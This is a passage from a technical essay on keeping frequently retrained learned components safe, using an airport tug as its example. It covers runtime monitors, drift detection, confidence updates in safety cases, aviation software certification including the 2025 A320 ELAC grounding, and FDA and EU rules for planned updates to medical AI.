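where d is the distance to the nearest obstacle, v is the tug's speed, T is the longest delay before the brakes act, a is the deceleration that the brakes can guarantee and m is a safety margin. The first term on the right is the distance the tug covers before it starts to slow down, and the second is its braking distance. At 15 km/h, with a delay of 0.3 seconds, a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared and a margin of 1 metre, the monitor has to take over when an obstacle is 6.6 metres away.

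The guarantee depends on these numbers being accurate. If a wet surface halves the deceleration, the distance rises to 10.9 metres. A monitor using the dry figure would brake at 6.6 metres, and the tug would still be moving at about 9 km/h when it reached the person.

Simplex suits systems that update themselves because the proof concerns the monitor, the simple controller and the brakes, so engineers can replace the planner every month without repeating the proof. But the protection covers only the hazard in the formula. A bad planner could still stop the tug in a taxi lane, and braking could even cause such a stop.

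In the traditional design, the simple controller stays in charge once it has taken over. In 2019, Phan and others proposed the Neural Simplex Architecture, a version for learned controllers that can hand control back. While the simple controller is driving, the system retrains the learned one, using the unsafe command that triggered the switch as an example of what to avoid. The learned controller regains control once the machine is safe enough. That condition has to be stricter than the one for switching to the simple controller, or the two controllers might keep passing control back and forth. On the tug, the planner might lose control at 6.6 metres and regain it only at 10. Phan and others tried the design on a ground rover that steers between obstacles and on an artificial pancreas.

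Safety in this design doesn't depend on whether the retraining works, because the monitor checks the retrained controller as strictly as before. But if every tug retrained itself after each takeover, the operator would soon have 1,000 different planners to test. The operator could instead collect recordings of all the takeovers and use them in the next central retraining.

The weak point of Simplex is the sensing. The formula needs the distance to the nearest obstacle, so if no sensor registers a person, the monitor will use the distance to whatever is behind them. A wider margin can allow for measurement errors of half a metre, but not for a person who is missing from the data. The monitor therefore can't take its distances from the learned detector it is supposed to guard against. It needs its own laser scanner and a check that the scanner is clean and working.

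The monitor's limits should also come from a source separate from the update. Guissouma and colleagues describe a process in which monitors in the car compare each updated component with its contract. If a component breaks its contract, the car reports this to the developers and, if the breach is serious enough, returns to the last good version or restricts the function. But the contract arrives in the same package as the update, so both could contain the same mistake. The tug's most important limits should stay in a part of the system that the monthly release can't change.

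### Detecting drift

A good release can become unsafe as conditions change, which engineers call drift. The tug's camera lenses may get scratched, or the airport may issue darker uniforms. A monitor that checks speed and distance may not reveal the problem until the tug fails to detect someone.

Some drift detectors use only the inputs. For example, they compare the brightness of this week's images with that of the test set and raise an alarm if the difference exceeds a fixed amount. This needs no labels, so it can run all day on every tug. But many changes in the images are harmless, such as a freshly painted wall, and some dangerous changes hardly affect the images. If a new shortcut leads workers to step out from behind parked containers, the images may look much the same as before.

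Other detectors track errors, or something that stands in for them, such as how often the laser scanner finds a solid object that the learned detector didn't report. A common method is the cumulative sum, which adds up each day's excess over an allowance:

S(today) = max(0, S(yesterday) + x − k)

Here x is the day's count and k is the allowance, and the alarm goes off when S passes a limit. Say the fleet normally has 20 such disagreements a day, and the operator sets the allowance at 25 and the limit at 30. One day with 50 disagreements raises S to 25, which isn't enough for an alarm. A lasting rise to 35 a day adds 10 to S each day and sets off the alarm on the fourth day.

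Frequent updates can hide slow drift. If the operator compares each month's data only with the previous month's, no single change looks large. Small losses add up unnoticed in the same way when each release only has to match the one before it. The operator can see the total change by also comparing each month's data with a fixed reference set.

### Revising the safety case from operating data

What the operator learns from driving should also change the safety case, which otherwise goes on making the claims it made on the day of approval. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, propose a way to do this automatically. They describe confidence in each claim with three numbers that add up to 1. If r observations support the claim and s count against it, then

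belief = r / (r + s + 2)

disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

Herd, Heinemann and colleagues use the example of a learned detector that finds traffic cones at roadworks. In testing, it found 2,334 cones and missed 106, so its recall (the share of cones it found) was 95.66%. This gives a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of less than 0.001. They then added some uncertainty by hand to allow for doubts about the quality of the test data.

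Once the detector is in use, a monitor examines its results in windows of ten images. An image counts as a violation if the detector misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. A window with no violations raises belief in the claim slightly and reduces uncertainty. A violation immediately moves some of the belief to disbelief. In an ordinary Bayesian calculation, by contrast, adding a window with two violations to the 2,440 test results would lower the estimate by less than 0.1 percentage points.

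Herd, Heinemann and colleagues deliberately depart from the Bayesian method to get a prompt warning. The resulting belief is therefore no longer an estimate of how often the detector succeeds, and someone has to judge what level should trigger a response. They suggest acting only when a drop persists for a set period, so that the system doesn't keep switching back and forth.

The method was tried only in a driving simulator. Belief fell when the detector missed cones, then recovered slowly. After a short drive at night, much of the uncertainty remained. The simulator records where every cone is, but a tug has no such record of the people around it, so the operator would need another way to identify people the detector missed.

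The results also depend on what the monitor counts. If a violation means missing at least half of the people in view, missing one out of three doesn't count. The monitor in the cone example also counts an image with no cones as a success, and the method treats successive windows as independent. At ten images a second, a tug facing a blank wall for a minute would collect 60 favourable windows. An operator should count only images with people in them, and no more than a few from each encounter.

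#### Keeping a separate estimate for each situation

A single performance estimate for all conditions can hide a serious weakness in a rare condition. In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) therefore divide the operating conditions into situations, such as rain at night, and keep a separate estimate for each. They tested this on a recent object detector and a large public dataset of driving images. The table shows how well the detector found people.

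| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated recall | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All conditions together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.083 |

The overall figure was 65.3%, but in fog at dawn or dusk the detector found only 5 of 22 people. With so few cases, the true rate there could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 45%. The method also pulls estimates based on little data towards 50%. For trucks in fog at night, the detector missed the only case, but the method estimated a recall of 33%, with an uncertainty of 0.67. An operator who saw these figures could keep the tugs out of fog until there were more recordings of it.

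When Herd and colleagues combined the situations again, weighting each by how often it occurs, the overall estimate was still 65.3%, but its stated uncertainty was about 21 times as large. This weighted result includes the uncertainty about rare situations, which simple pooling averages away. But the uncertainty was still only 0.0017, so anyone who read only the overall result would not know about the fog.

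The tug's identification of its situation may be uncertain. If it puts the probability of rain at 80%, the method counts 80% of each result towards rain and 20% towards dry weather. Systematic mistakes are more harmful. When Herd and colleagues deliberately filed some results from clear days under fog, the estimate for fog became too favourable. There were so few real fog cases that even a small number of misfiled results had a visible effect.

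The number of situations also grows quickly. Ten yes-or-no conditions already make 1,024 of them, and most would have hardly any data.

Herd and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives old results the same weight as new ones, so it can miss drift. If the tug's detector has found 9,900 of 10,000 people and scratched lenses then reduce its recall from 99% to 90%, the combined estimate is still 98.2% after another 1,000 people. Counting only results from the last few weeks, or giving older results less weight, would reveal the decline sooner but leave less evidence about rare situations.

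Monthly retraining makes this choice harder, because the old results come from a detector that the tugs no longer use. An operator that discards them with each release may never have enough data on fog, but counting them in full would credit the new detector in the safety case with successes it didn't achieve. The right weight depends on how confident the operator is that the new detector is no worse than the old one in that situation. Comparing the two releases on the same recordings can provide some evidence of this, but the recordings of fog at dawn may include only a few dozen people.

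## What aviation requires of a software update

In aviation, the maker of a software update has to show again that everything the change affects is safe, because the old version's record doesn't automatically apply to the new one. An airline can't install the update without approval. These rules don't cover airport tugs, but they show how a strict approval system works and what problems it can still miss.

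### How the effect of a failure sets the work

Aircraft software gets an assurance level from A to E, based on the worst effect a failure could have. DO-178C, a standard published in 2011 by the American body RTCA (the European equivalent is ED-12C), lists what the developer has to show at each level.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives to meet | Of these, with independence | How much of the code tests must exercise |
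|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 | Every statement and decision, and the separate effect of each condition |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 | Every statement, and every outcome of each decision |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | No set amount |
| E | None | 0 | 0 | No set amount |

One objective, for example, is that developers can trace the code to written requirements. "With independence" means someone other than the author, or a suitable tool, has to do the check. Authors may check most of their own work at Level D, but other people have to check much of it at Level A.

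An example illustrates the last column. Suppose a program raises the panels that slow an aircraft after landing if the pilot has armed the system and either there is weight on the wheels or the wheels are spinning. At Level C, one test in which the panels go up may run every line. Level B also needs a test in which they stay down. Level A needs at least four tests, which must include, for each of the three conditions, a pair in which changing only that condition changes the result. Engineers write the tests from the requirements, so if the tests never reach some of the code, a test or a requirement is missing, or somebody added code that no requirement called for.

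The law doesn't require anyone to use DO-178C. But the FAA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) both accept it as the definitive way to show that aircraft software complies with their rules, according to *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who all work for aerospace companies.

### One change, from request to aircraft

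Suppose airline pilots report false warnings about a speed sensor in heavy rain. The flight-control software compares three sensors and rejects one that disagrees with the other two for more than 0.1 seconds. An engineer at the manufacturer suggests waiting 0.3 seconds.

Before anyone edits the code, the manufacturer records the problem and carries out a change impact analysis. In the analysis, engineers find that the same 0.1-second limit also sets how long the flight controls keep using a bad reading. The request about a nuisance warning therefore requires a change to Level A software, and the engineers have to work out what the aircraft could do in the extra 0.2 seconds.

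If the longer wait is acceptable, the team revises the requirement, then the code and the tests. Colleagues who didn't write the change review it. The team reruns the affected tests, checks that they still exercise the code as Level A requires, and confirms that the program still finishes its calculations on time. A new compiler (the program that turns source code into machine instructions) or a new processor would also need an impact analysis, even if the source code stayed the same.

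The manufacturer lists the exact files in the new version, the tools used to build it, and any known remaining faults. An approved design organisation can often approve small changes, while the aviation authority is more closely involved in large ones. The approved software gets its own part number, and the manufacturer sends airlines a service bulletin that lists the aircraft the software is for and explains how to install it.

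Loading the software is a maintenance task. A mechanic transfers it to the parked aircraft, checks that the computer reports the right part number, runs the prescribed tests and signs for the work. Some newer aircraft can receive the files wirelessly, but maintenance staff still control the installation. A tug that fetches, checks and installs its own detector has no equivalent of the mechanic's signature or the airline's decision to accept the new version.

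### The A320 grounding of November 2025

The largest recent test of this system began on 30 October 2025. A JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark with 124 people on board was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose dropped without a command from the pilots. The aircraft lost about 100 feet, and 18 passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries, according to NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that republishes US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) records. The crew diverted to Tampa.

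The uncontrolled movement lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it, according to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, an entry by the French accident investigators, BEA. It probably happened as control switched between two elevator and aileron computers, or ELACs, which move surfaces on the tail and wings. JetBlue's fault report, quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*, identified the second ELAC as the cause, and the airline replaced it.

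#### The suspect software

The aircraft had an ELAC B computer with the newest software standard, L104. Airbus had developed L104, the update under suspicion, to reduce the risk of pilots losing control in flight, according to AeroMorning's *Why Has the ELAC L104 Alert Turned into a Global Recall?*. L104 was conventional software that programmers had written, and it did not learn from data.

On 28 November Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data that the flight controls depend on. A fast particle can change a single stored bit from 0 to 1. In the highest bit of a 16-bit number, that change turns 100 into 32,868. Airbus told airlines that the ELAC B flight-control computer was vulnerable when running software version L104, but not when running earlier versions.

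Aircraft designers have known about such errors for decades. *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?* (Daniels, 2025), a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, describes one defence from Daniels's work on the A380's landing gear. The software kept three copies of each critical value, so that it could detect a damaged copy and restore it from the others. Daniels guesses that L104 introduced a new function without protecting all the data that function needed. He is an experienced avionics engineer, but he had no inside knowledge of L104, and the investigators have not confirmed his explanation. Thales, which makes the computer, told Reuters that the computer met Airbus's specification and that Thales was not responsible for the software for the function in question (Hepher, Lampert and Catchpole, 2025, *Airbus issues major A320 recall after flight-control incident*).

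#### Going back to L103+

EASA issued an emergency directive on the same day as the Airbus announcement. Airlines had to return each affected aircraft to the previous standard, L103+, before its next flight, but they could fly it up to three times without passengers to reach a place where mechanics could do the work. The FAA issued a similar order for 545 aircraft registered in the United States.

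The two orders and others like them affected some 6,000 aircraft, about 60% of the A320-family jets in service, according to Aviation Week's *EASA Orders Immediate Airbus A320 Flight Control Software Changes* (2025). Most needed only the old software, which took two or three hours to load. American Airlines had four of its 209 affected aircraft left to fix by the morning of 29 November. About 1,000 of the oldest aircraft needed hardware changes, which took longer. Avianca, with 70% of its fleet affected, stopped selling tickets until 8 December.

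Airlines could revert to L103+ quickly because it was a complete, approved version that had been in service for years, and because their records showed which aircraft had L104. If each A320 had been adjusting its own software in service, the airlines would have had no single earlier version to go back to.

#### What the investigators have established

The NTSB published a preliminary report on 29 January 2026, according to AeroInside. The latest record on NTSB Reports lists a "concern with ELAC software design" as a possible contributing factor and the investigation as open. The NTSB has not yet given a probable cause.

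European regulators have been just as careful. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the emergency directive in July, still calls a malfunction of the computer only a "possible contributing factor". It keeps the ban on L104 and also allows later ELACs that Airbus has approved for the aircraft, but it does not name a corrected successor to L104. An airline that went back to L103+ therefore lost whatever protection L104 had added, at least until it could install a newer ELAC.

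EASA judged that in the worst case the fault could move the elevators enough to load the aircraft's structure beyond its strength. Software that could do this belongs at Level A, the most demanding level of DO-178C. If L104 is the cause, a serious fault got through that level and onto more than half the fleet.

A staged release might not have found the fault either. If a fault appears once in a million flight hours, 60 aircraft flying eight hours a day would take nearly six years on average to encounter it, while 6,000 would take about three weeks. Nobody outside the investigation knows the rate for L104, but airlines need a fast way to return to the previous version, even when the new software has passed every check.

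### Why learned components do not fit

DO-178C assumes that people write down what a program should do, and that others can trace each requirement to the code. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that this tracing fails for a neural network, because nobody can identify the weights that carry out a particular requirement.

The rule about exercising the code is also less useful for neural networks. A program that runs one performs the same sequence of multiplications and additions for every image, so it uses every neuron each time. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that a single test can therefore reach 100% coverage. One picture of an empty lane would satisfy the rule for the tug's detector without showing whether the detector can find people. Retraining would leave the code unchanged, so the same picture would still be enough.

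Moving a network from the large computers used to train it to the smaller, slower processor on the aircraft can introduce further errors, because that processor may store the weights less precisely. A detector that scored a crouching worker just above the threshold in the laboratory could score the same worker just below it on the vehicle.

In *Special condition trustworthiness of machine learning based systems*, the UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) considers the rules for small aeroplanes inadequate for machine learning. A special condition is an extra requirement for a design feature that the existing rules did not foresee.

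### The draft standard for machine learning

Since 2019, a joint committee of EUROCAE (the European body that publishes ED-12C) and the American body SAE International has been working on a standard for learned components. It will appear as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States.

SAE International and EUROCAE have not yet published the standard. Their 2025 presentation to the FAA, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, gave June 2026 as the target, after a first vote produced about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* page still lists the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026.

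The draft covers only models that engineers train on labelled examples before installation and that don't change in service. It also stops at Level C, so a developer can't use it for a function that a safety assessment puts at Level A or B. SAE International and EUROCAE say these limits guard against the uncertainties of a new technology, and they describe the restriction on training as a way of "preventing online learning".

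Within those limits, the draft adds a second set of steps to the usual design and testing. Engineers first define what the learned component has to do, collect suitable data, train the model and verify it. They then put the model into aircraft software or hardware and verify it again to make sure it still performs as well. From that point, the presentation treats the model like any other software, which is either correct and qualified or not.

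A frozen detector that the operator retrains centrally could fit this pattern, because the draft excludes models that learn in service but not new releases of a frozen model. The draft still could not be used for the tug's detector, however rarely the operator retrained it. On the aviation scale, the death of one ramp worker is a hazardous event, which would put software that could cause it at Level B.

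The committee plans a second issue that would cover more techniques, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. EUROCAE does not expect to finish a supporting report on reinforcement learning until mid-2027. There appears to be no date for Levels A and B, and Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee has not agreed on any guidance for them.

### What EASA proposes

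EASA has published a series of concept papers telling applicants what evidence it expects before binding rules exist. Issue 2, from March 2024, introduced the main ideas in their present form. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will initially accept only offline supervised learning (training with labelled examples before installation) and exclude learned parts from Levels A and B. A developer also cannot claim a lower level merely because the learned part is a small piece of a larger system.

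The central idea is learning assurance. Under EASA's definition, quoted by Bezzecchi and colleagues, this involves showing that errors in a "data-driven learning process have been identified and corrected". Developers must document how they produced each version of the model, from the raw data to the final weights. If they change the computer that runs the model or the tools that build it, earlier approval does not automatically carry over, and they must analyse which evidence no longer holds.

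A developer releasing monthly updates would need to be able to reconstruct twelve training runs a year. Much of this work could be automated, since a program can record which images and settings it used. Judging whether the new recordings represent next month's conditions is harder to automate.

#### From guidance to rules

On 10 November 2025 EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, in Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. The notice responds to the European Union's AI Act and deals with AI assurance, human factors and ethics. EASA expects it to maintain the current level of safety. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the notice covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them, and includes unsupervised learning, in which a model finds patterns in unlabelled data. It is therefore broader on this point than the draft ED-324.

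These rules are not in force. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, from September 2026, reports that public comments closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal is meant to apply the general framework to particular fields. EASA's task also covers airports, so it could eventually affect vehicles like the tug, although its requirements for them are not yet known.

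Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper followed on 3 June 2026. According to EASA (2026), it adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and facts, and explores "advanced automation", where the human user may be remote or absent. A driverless tug with a remote operator would resemble advanced automation. Comments closed on 12 August, and the paper remains a proposal. An engineer can train a model by trial and error in a simulator and then freeze it, so the wider scope does not imply permission for models that keep learning in service.

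#### Updates and operation in service

EASA treats approval as the start of a continuing duty to monitor the system. In a September 2026 paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, it warns that AI systems may be sensitive to "model updates" as well as to changes in data or surroundings (EASA, 2026). It suggests asking applicants how they will detect and manage "performance degradation, data drift, cyber threats, misuse, incidents and unexpected behaviour" after deployment.

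In continuous safety assessment, the developer records data in service and uses them to check whether the assumptions behind the approval still hold. An early example may be a system that detects other aircraft. According to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*, EASA's AI programme manager said that the system might be certified early in 2026 and that such an assessment would support it in service. For the tug, the assessment could reveal drift, but it would not permit the operator to install a retrained detector.

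The September paper is also relevant to automatic checkers. An AI tool may not need its own approval if people fully and independently verify its output. If an organisation relies on the output in safety-related work without such checks, EASA wants the tool qualified to a level that matches the risk. By that reasoning, an AI program that labels the tug's test scenes would also need strong evidence to support it if nobody reviews the labels.

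### The FAA's "learned" and "learning" systems

The FAA prefers to work out its rules from individual projects. Its 2024 roadmap for AI safety separates "learned" AI, which engineers train and then freeze, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in operation. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the first approvals will be for learned models that receive no updates after deployment.

The tug's detector is a learned system under this distinction because it stays frozen throughout the month. But the operator replaces it every month, so it would not match the FAA's description of a model that stays as it was when deployed. The roadmap does not rule out approving a new release, but it offers no established way to do so every month.

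Collins Aerospace has already taken a small neural network through this process. The network recommends an efficient cruising altitude, and the company and the FAA agreed on what evidence would show that it met the rules. Although it is a Level D function and the pilot decides whether to follow its advice, it had to meet the usual requirements in full. The case shows that existing procedures can handle a simple learned component, but not that they can handle one as complex and critical as a detector that has to keep a vehicle from hitting people.

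The FAA also has doubts about the draft ED-324, because the draft focuses on how developers build a model. The agency wants more evidence about the finished model, including its expected error, how much its output changes when the input changes slightly, and whether the data cover all valid inputs. This approach could suit frequent updates better than a long review of the development process, since an operator could measure every new model against the same requirements.

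### NASA's F-15 flights

In the 2000s, NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System project flew adaptive control on a modified F-15 fighter to find out whether a neural network could help pilots control a damaged aeroplane. Learning in flight is attractive for this task because designers can prepare a frozen program only for the kinds of damage they think of.

In 2007, Bosworth and Williams-Hayes of NASA reported on one set of tests of an F-15 that had a conventional controller and a neural network. The controller compared the aircraft's movement with the movement a healthy aircraft should make in response to the pilot. The network added corrections to the controller's commands. It kept changing its own weights in flight to reduce the difference, but its basic design and target stayed the same.

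To imitate damage, the researchers locked one of the two stabilators, the halves of the horizontal tail. When only one works, a command to raise the nose also tends to roll the aircraft. Test pilots then tried to hold formation with another aircraft, both with and without the network.

Adaptation generally improved the aircraft's response in pitch, the up-and-down movement of its nose. In roll, however, pilots tended towards pilot-induced oscillation, in which a pilot's corrections and the aircraft's responses make each other worse. A system that adapted correctly by its own measure could therefore still make part of the pilot's job harder.

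The experiment was safe to fly because the researchers limited the corrections the network could make, and the pilot could switch off the experimental system and return to conventional control. The damage was simulated, so switching off the system also restored a fully working tail, which would not be possible on an airliner with real damage. A small number of research flights also could not show that adaptation goes wrong rarely enough for an aircraft carrying passengers.

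### Frozen models and slow updates

At present, the case for excluding adaptive systems is strong for functions whose failure could kill people. An authority that approves a frozen model knows which weights it has approved, but to approve an adaptive one it would need evidence about every set of weights the system might reach, or evidence that limits on the system keep the aircraft safe whatever the weights are. Such limits can work when the system makes small corrections to a flight control, but they can't protect against a detector failing to report a person.

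An operator can retrain a frozen model as often as it likes. Most of the delay in updating it comes from checking and approving each version, rather than from freezing the model. The operator can weigh that delay against the risk of installing a bad release.

Suppose the tug fleet has 10 near misses a month and a new detector would cut them to 8. If a full review takes six months, waiting for it costs 12 near misses. But suppose there is also a chance that the detector is bad and would cause 100 a month, or 90 more than now, until the operator withdrew it a month later. Installing it at once is the better choice, on average, only if

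12 × (1 − p) > 90 × p

where p is the chance that it is bad. The two sides are equal when p is about 12%. With a 5% chance of a bad release, the six-month wait does more harm than good. With a 20% chance, the wait is worth it.

Aviation has good reason to favor waiting. The calculation treats every near miss alike and assumes that the operator notices a bad release within a month, whereas a single flight-control error can destroy an aircraft before anyone knows that the software is at fault. But in the same calculation, better automatic tests lower p and a faster return to the old version lowers the 90, so both make it reasonable to approve improvements sooner.

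Airlines, as well as regulators, can slow the adoption of an update. The FAA is investigating a fault in some Boeing 737 Max jets that could disengage an automatic guidance system during an aborted landing, according to CBS News' *FAA investigates software glitch in some Boeing 737 Max jets*. Ostrower (2026) reports in *Why U.S. airlines balked at adopting Boeing’s latest 737 Max software versions* that this is one of many bugs that have led US airlines to avoid updating the aircraft's flight management software. The airlines could decline the newer versions because the software doesn't install itself, but they also go without any improvements in those versions.

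A tug operator could borrow this arrangement and still retrain every month. Each detector would be a frozen release with its own record, and a named person at each airport would decide whether to accept it. The operator could also rely on the laser-based stop to prevent fatal collisions, and develop it to the higher level. The learned detector might then qualify for a lower level, but only if a safety assessment showed that the laser stop would protect a worker the detector missed.

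## What medical-device rules require of a software update

Medical-device regulators have gone further than aviation authorities in accepting frequent retraining. In the United States, a manufacturer can get advance permission for a series of updates, possibly including ones that install themselves, and then release each one without asking again. The permission covers only the changes and tests that the manufacturer described beforehand.

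### The ordinary rule and why retraining strains it

Most moderate-risk devices in the US reach the market through a 510(k), a submission in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The maker has to file a new 510(k) before selling a changed version if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The rule for the highest-risk devices is stricter and, with some exceptions, covers any change that affects safety or effectiveness. For smaller changes, the maker tests the new version and records the change in its own files.

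The FDA applied this rule in May 2026 to BMC Medical, a Chinese maker of breathing machines for people with sleep apnoea. The agency had cleared one of the company's machines in 2016. *BMC Medical Co., Ltd* (2026), the FDA's warning letter, describes a later model with new software that could tell whether a patient's breathing weakened because the airway had narrowed or because the brain was sending weaker signals. Doctors may use such data to adjust treatment. The model also had new electronics and different sound-damping materials, and the FDA concluded that the changes together required a new 510(k), which BMC had not filed.

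This works well enough for a product that changes every few years. The FDA aims to review a 510(k) within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the maker's answers. If a company retrained its stroke-detection software every month and each release needed a 510(k), about three releases would be under review at any time, and each would be three months old when it reached hospitals. The National Law Review describes repeated adjustment as inherent to AI software and hard to fit with filing a separate application for each change.

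### What a change control plan contains

In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit power to authorise a predetermined change control plan along with a device. The maker can then make the planned changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan's methods. The FDA issued its current guidance for AI devices, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), in August 2025. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) shows that this guidance has the same three-part structure as the December 2024 edition. The guidance isn't binding, but a maker that departs from an authorised plan may be breaking the law.

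The first part, the description of modifications, lists a limited number of specific changes. A maker might plan to improve accuracy by retraining on more data of the same kind, to accept images from another make of scanner, or to improve results for a group of patients within the approved population. The maker also has to say how often it expects to update the device.

The second part, the modification protocol, sets out how the maker will develop, test and install each change.

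| Part of the protocol | What the maker settles beforehand |
|---|---|
| Data | Where new cases will come from, how experts will decide the right answer for each, and how test cases will stay out of training |
| Retraining | Which parts of the model may change, and what triggers retraining, such as a set amount of new data |
| Performance evaluation | The measures, statistical tests and pass criteria for each change |
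| Update procedure | How the update reaches devices, what users are told, how the maker monitors the result, and when it would return to an earlier version |

Several of the FDA's recommendations address weaknesses that also affect the tug. Test cases should generally come from different hospitals than the training cases. If the maker reuses test cases, it should explain how it will stop developers from learning too much about them. The agency also asks whether mistakes in the reference answers tend to occur on the same cases as the software's mistakes, as they would if one program had labelled both the training and the test data.

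The maker should compare each new version with both the original device and the latest modified one to catch bio-creep. Another company that bases a 510(k) on the device has to compare its own product with the version the FDA reviewed, without the changes later made under the plan. A later version can be used for that comparison only after the FDA has cleared it in a separate submission.

The third part, the impact assessment, weighs the benefits and risks of each change, first on its own and then in combination with the others. Suppose one change makes an alarm more sensitive and another connects it to a noisier sensor. Each might cause a tolerable number of extra false alarms, but together they might cause so many that nurses start to ignore the alarm. The assessment should also cover effects on the rest of the device, including its hardware.

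### Automatic updates and local versions

In its plan, a maker has to state whether software or people will carry out each change. The FDA will consider automatic updates, including continuous learning, which the draft aviation standard excludes. The FDA calls automatic updates more complex and suggests that makers limit what the software may change by itself. For example, a plan might let a monitor adjust its alarm threshold only between 0.4 and 0.6. The agency also asks how the maker will check critical functions, such as alarms, after an update and whether users can decline one.

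The guidance also allows different hospitals to have different versions. The plan has to explain what local conditions justify a separate version, and the information supplied to each hospital should describe the version used there. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, software recommends ventilator settings, and the manufacturer retrains it to work better for patients with a particular disorder at particular sites.

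A software version used at only one hospital needs evidence from that hospital, and that evidence may be scarce. Even if the version caught all 60 relevant emergencies that a hospital recorded in a year, it could still miss up to about 5% of them in the long run. A maker with 50 such hospitals could pool their results to test one shared model, but if each hospital has its own model, pooling can hide a failure in one of them.

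### What stays outside a plan

A plan can't change a device's intended use, which is its general purpose. It also can't usually change the indications for use, which specify the condition and the patients the device is for. The FDA considers most such changes too hard to assess in advance. It gives hypothetical examples of changes that a plan can and can't make.

| Device | Change the plan allows | Change that needs a new submission |
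|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care monitor | Fewer false alarms at about the same sensitivity | A claim to predict a crisis before it starts |
| Skin-lesion software for doctors | More smartphones whose cameras meet a set specification | A heat-sensing camera, or a version for patients |
| Software that checks feeding tubes on X-rays | Better detection and more types of X-ray machine | Detecting a collapsed lung |
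| Imaging system for possible cancers | Faster detection without falling below set accuracy limits | Use on patients outside the approved population |

A listed change can also fall outside the plan if the maker uses a different method. In another version of the ventilator example, the maker retrained the software as planned but had to use a different reference standard to decide which settings were right, so it needed a new submission. Changing the plan itself generally requires one too, because otherwise a company could get a strict plan authorised and relax it later.

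### A worked example

The FDA's guidance uses an intensive-care monitor to show how a test under a plan works. The software analyses heart signals, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The maker wants to retrain it to reduce false alarms. To pass, the new version must raise significantly fewer false alarms, and its sensitivity must stay within a non-inferiority margin of the original's. The guidance uses letters in place of threshold values, so the numbers below are made up.

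Suppose the margin is 3 percentage points and the maker tests both versions on 1,000 new episodes. The original detects 900. The retrained version detects 20 that the original missed but misses 24 that the original caught, so it detects 896. Its sensitivity is 0.4 points lower, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 1.7 points to a gain of 0.9. Even a loss of 1.7 points would be within the margin. False alarms fall from 400 to 300, which is unlikely to be due to chance unless a few patients caused most of the false alarms. The maker can install the new version, update the labelling and tell users about the change without filing a new submission.

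With only 200 episodes, a release that repaired 4 misses and added 5 would fail, because the worst plausible loss would be 3.4 points.

The example also has a gap because it applies the margin only to the comparison with the original device, so a later update could lose the improvements that earlier ones made. The recommended comparison with the latest version would reveal the loss, but would block the release only if the plan also set a margin for that comparison.

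#### When an update fails

If a release fails its criteria and the maker can't resolve the failure, the maker has to record it and leave the change out, so the device stays on its existing version. The maker may test again if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan. Baumhardt (2025), in *Small Change*, notes that the FDA added this distinction after the draft guidance.

Retesting makes sense if, for example, a computer fault corrupted half the test files. It is harder to justify if the maker only believes that the test cases were unusually difficult. The maker investigates why its own release failed, and the guidance doesn't limit the number of retests. Each retest gives a bad release another chance to pass. A plan could reduce this risk by stating in advance which faults justify a retest and how many retests the maker may run.

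### The European Union's approach

The EU's AI Act also allows for changes planned in advance. A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance, or a change to the system's intended purpose. For systems that keep learning in service, changes that the provider determined in advance and described in its technical documentation do not count as substantial. The general definition also leaves room for planned updates to frozen models, such as monthly central retraining. The Act gives less detail than the FDA's guidance on what such a plan should contain.

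The Act also requires providers to control feedback loops in systems that keep learning. In a feedback loop, a system's outputs distort the data it later learns from. An intensive-care alarm could easily create one. Suppose it correctly warns of 100 crises and nurses prevent 60 of them. If the records label those 60 warnings as false alarms because no crisis followed, retraining will teach the software to stay silent in the cases where it helped most. The maker would have to record what the nurses did and exclude or relabel the prevented crises.

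*The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* (Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues, 2026) explains that the AI Act uses the assessment procedure in the law that already covers a product. The paper is about machinery, but the original Act treats medical devices in the same way. An AI device counts as high-risk if medical-device law requires it to be examined by a notified body, an independent organisation that assesses products. Medical-device law also has its own rules on significant changes, so a planned update that doesn't count as substantial under the AI Act may still need the notified body's approval.

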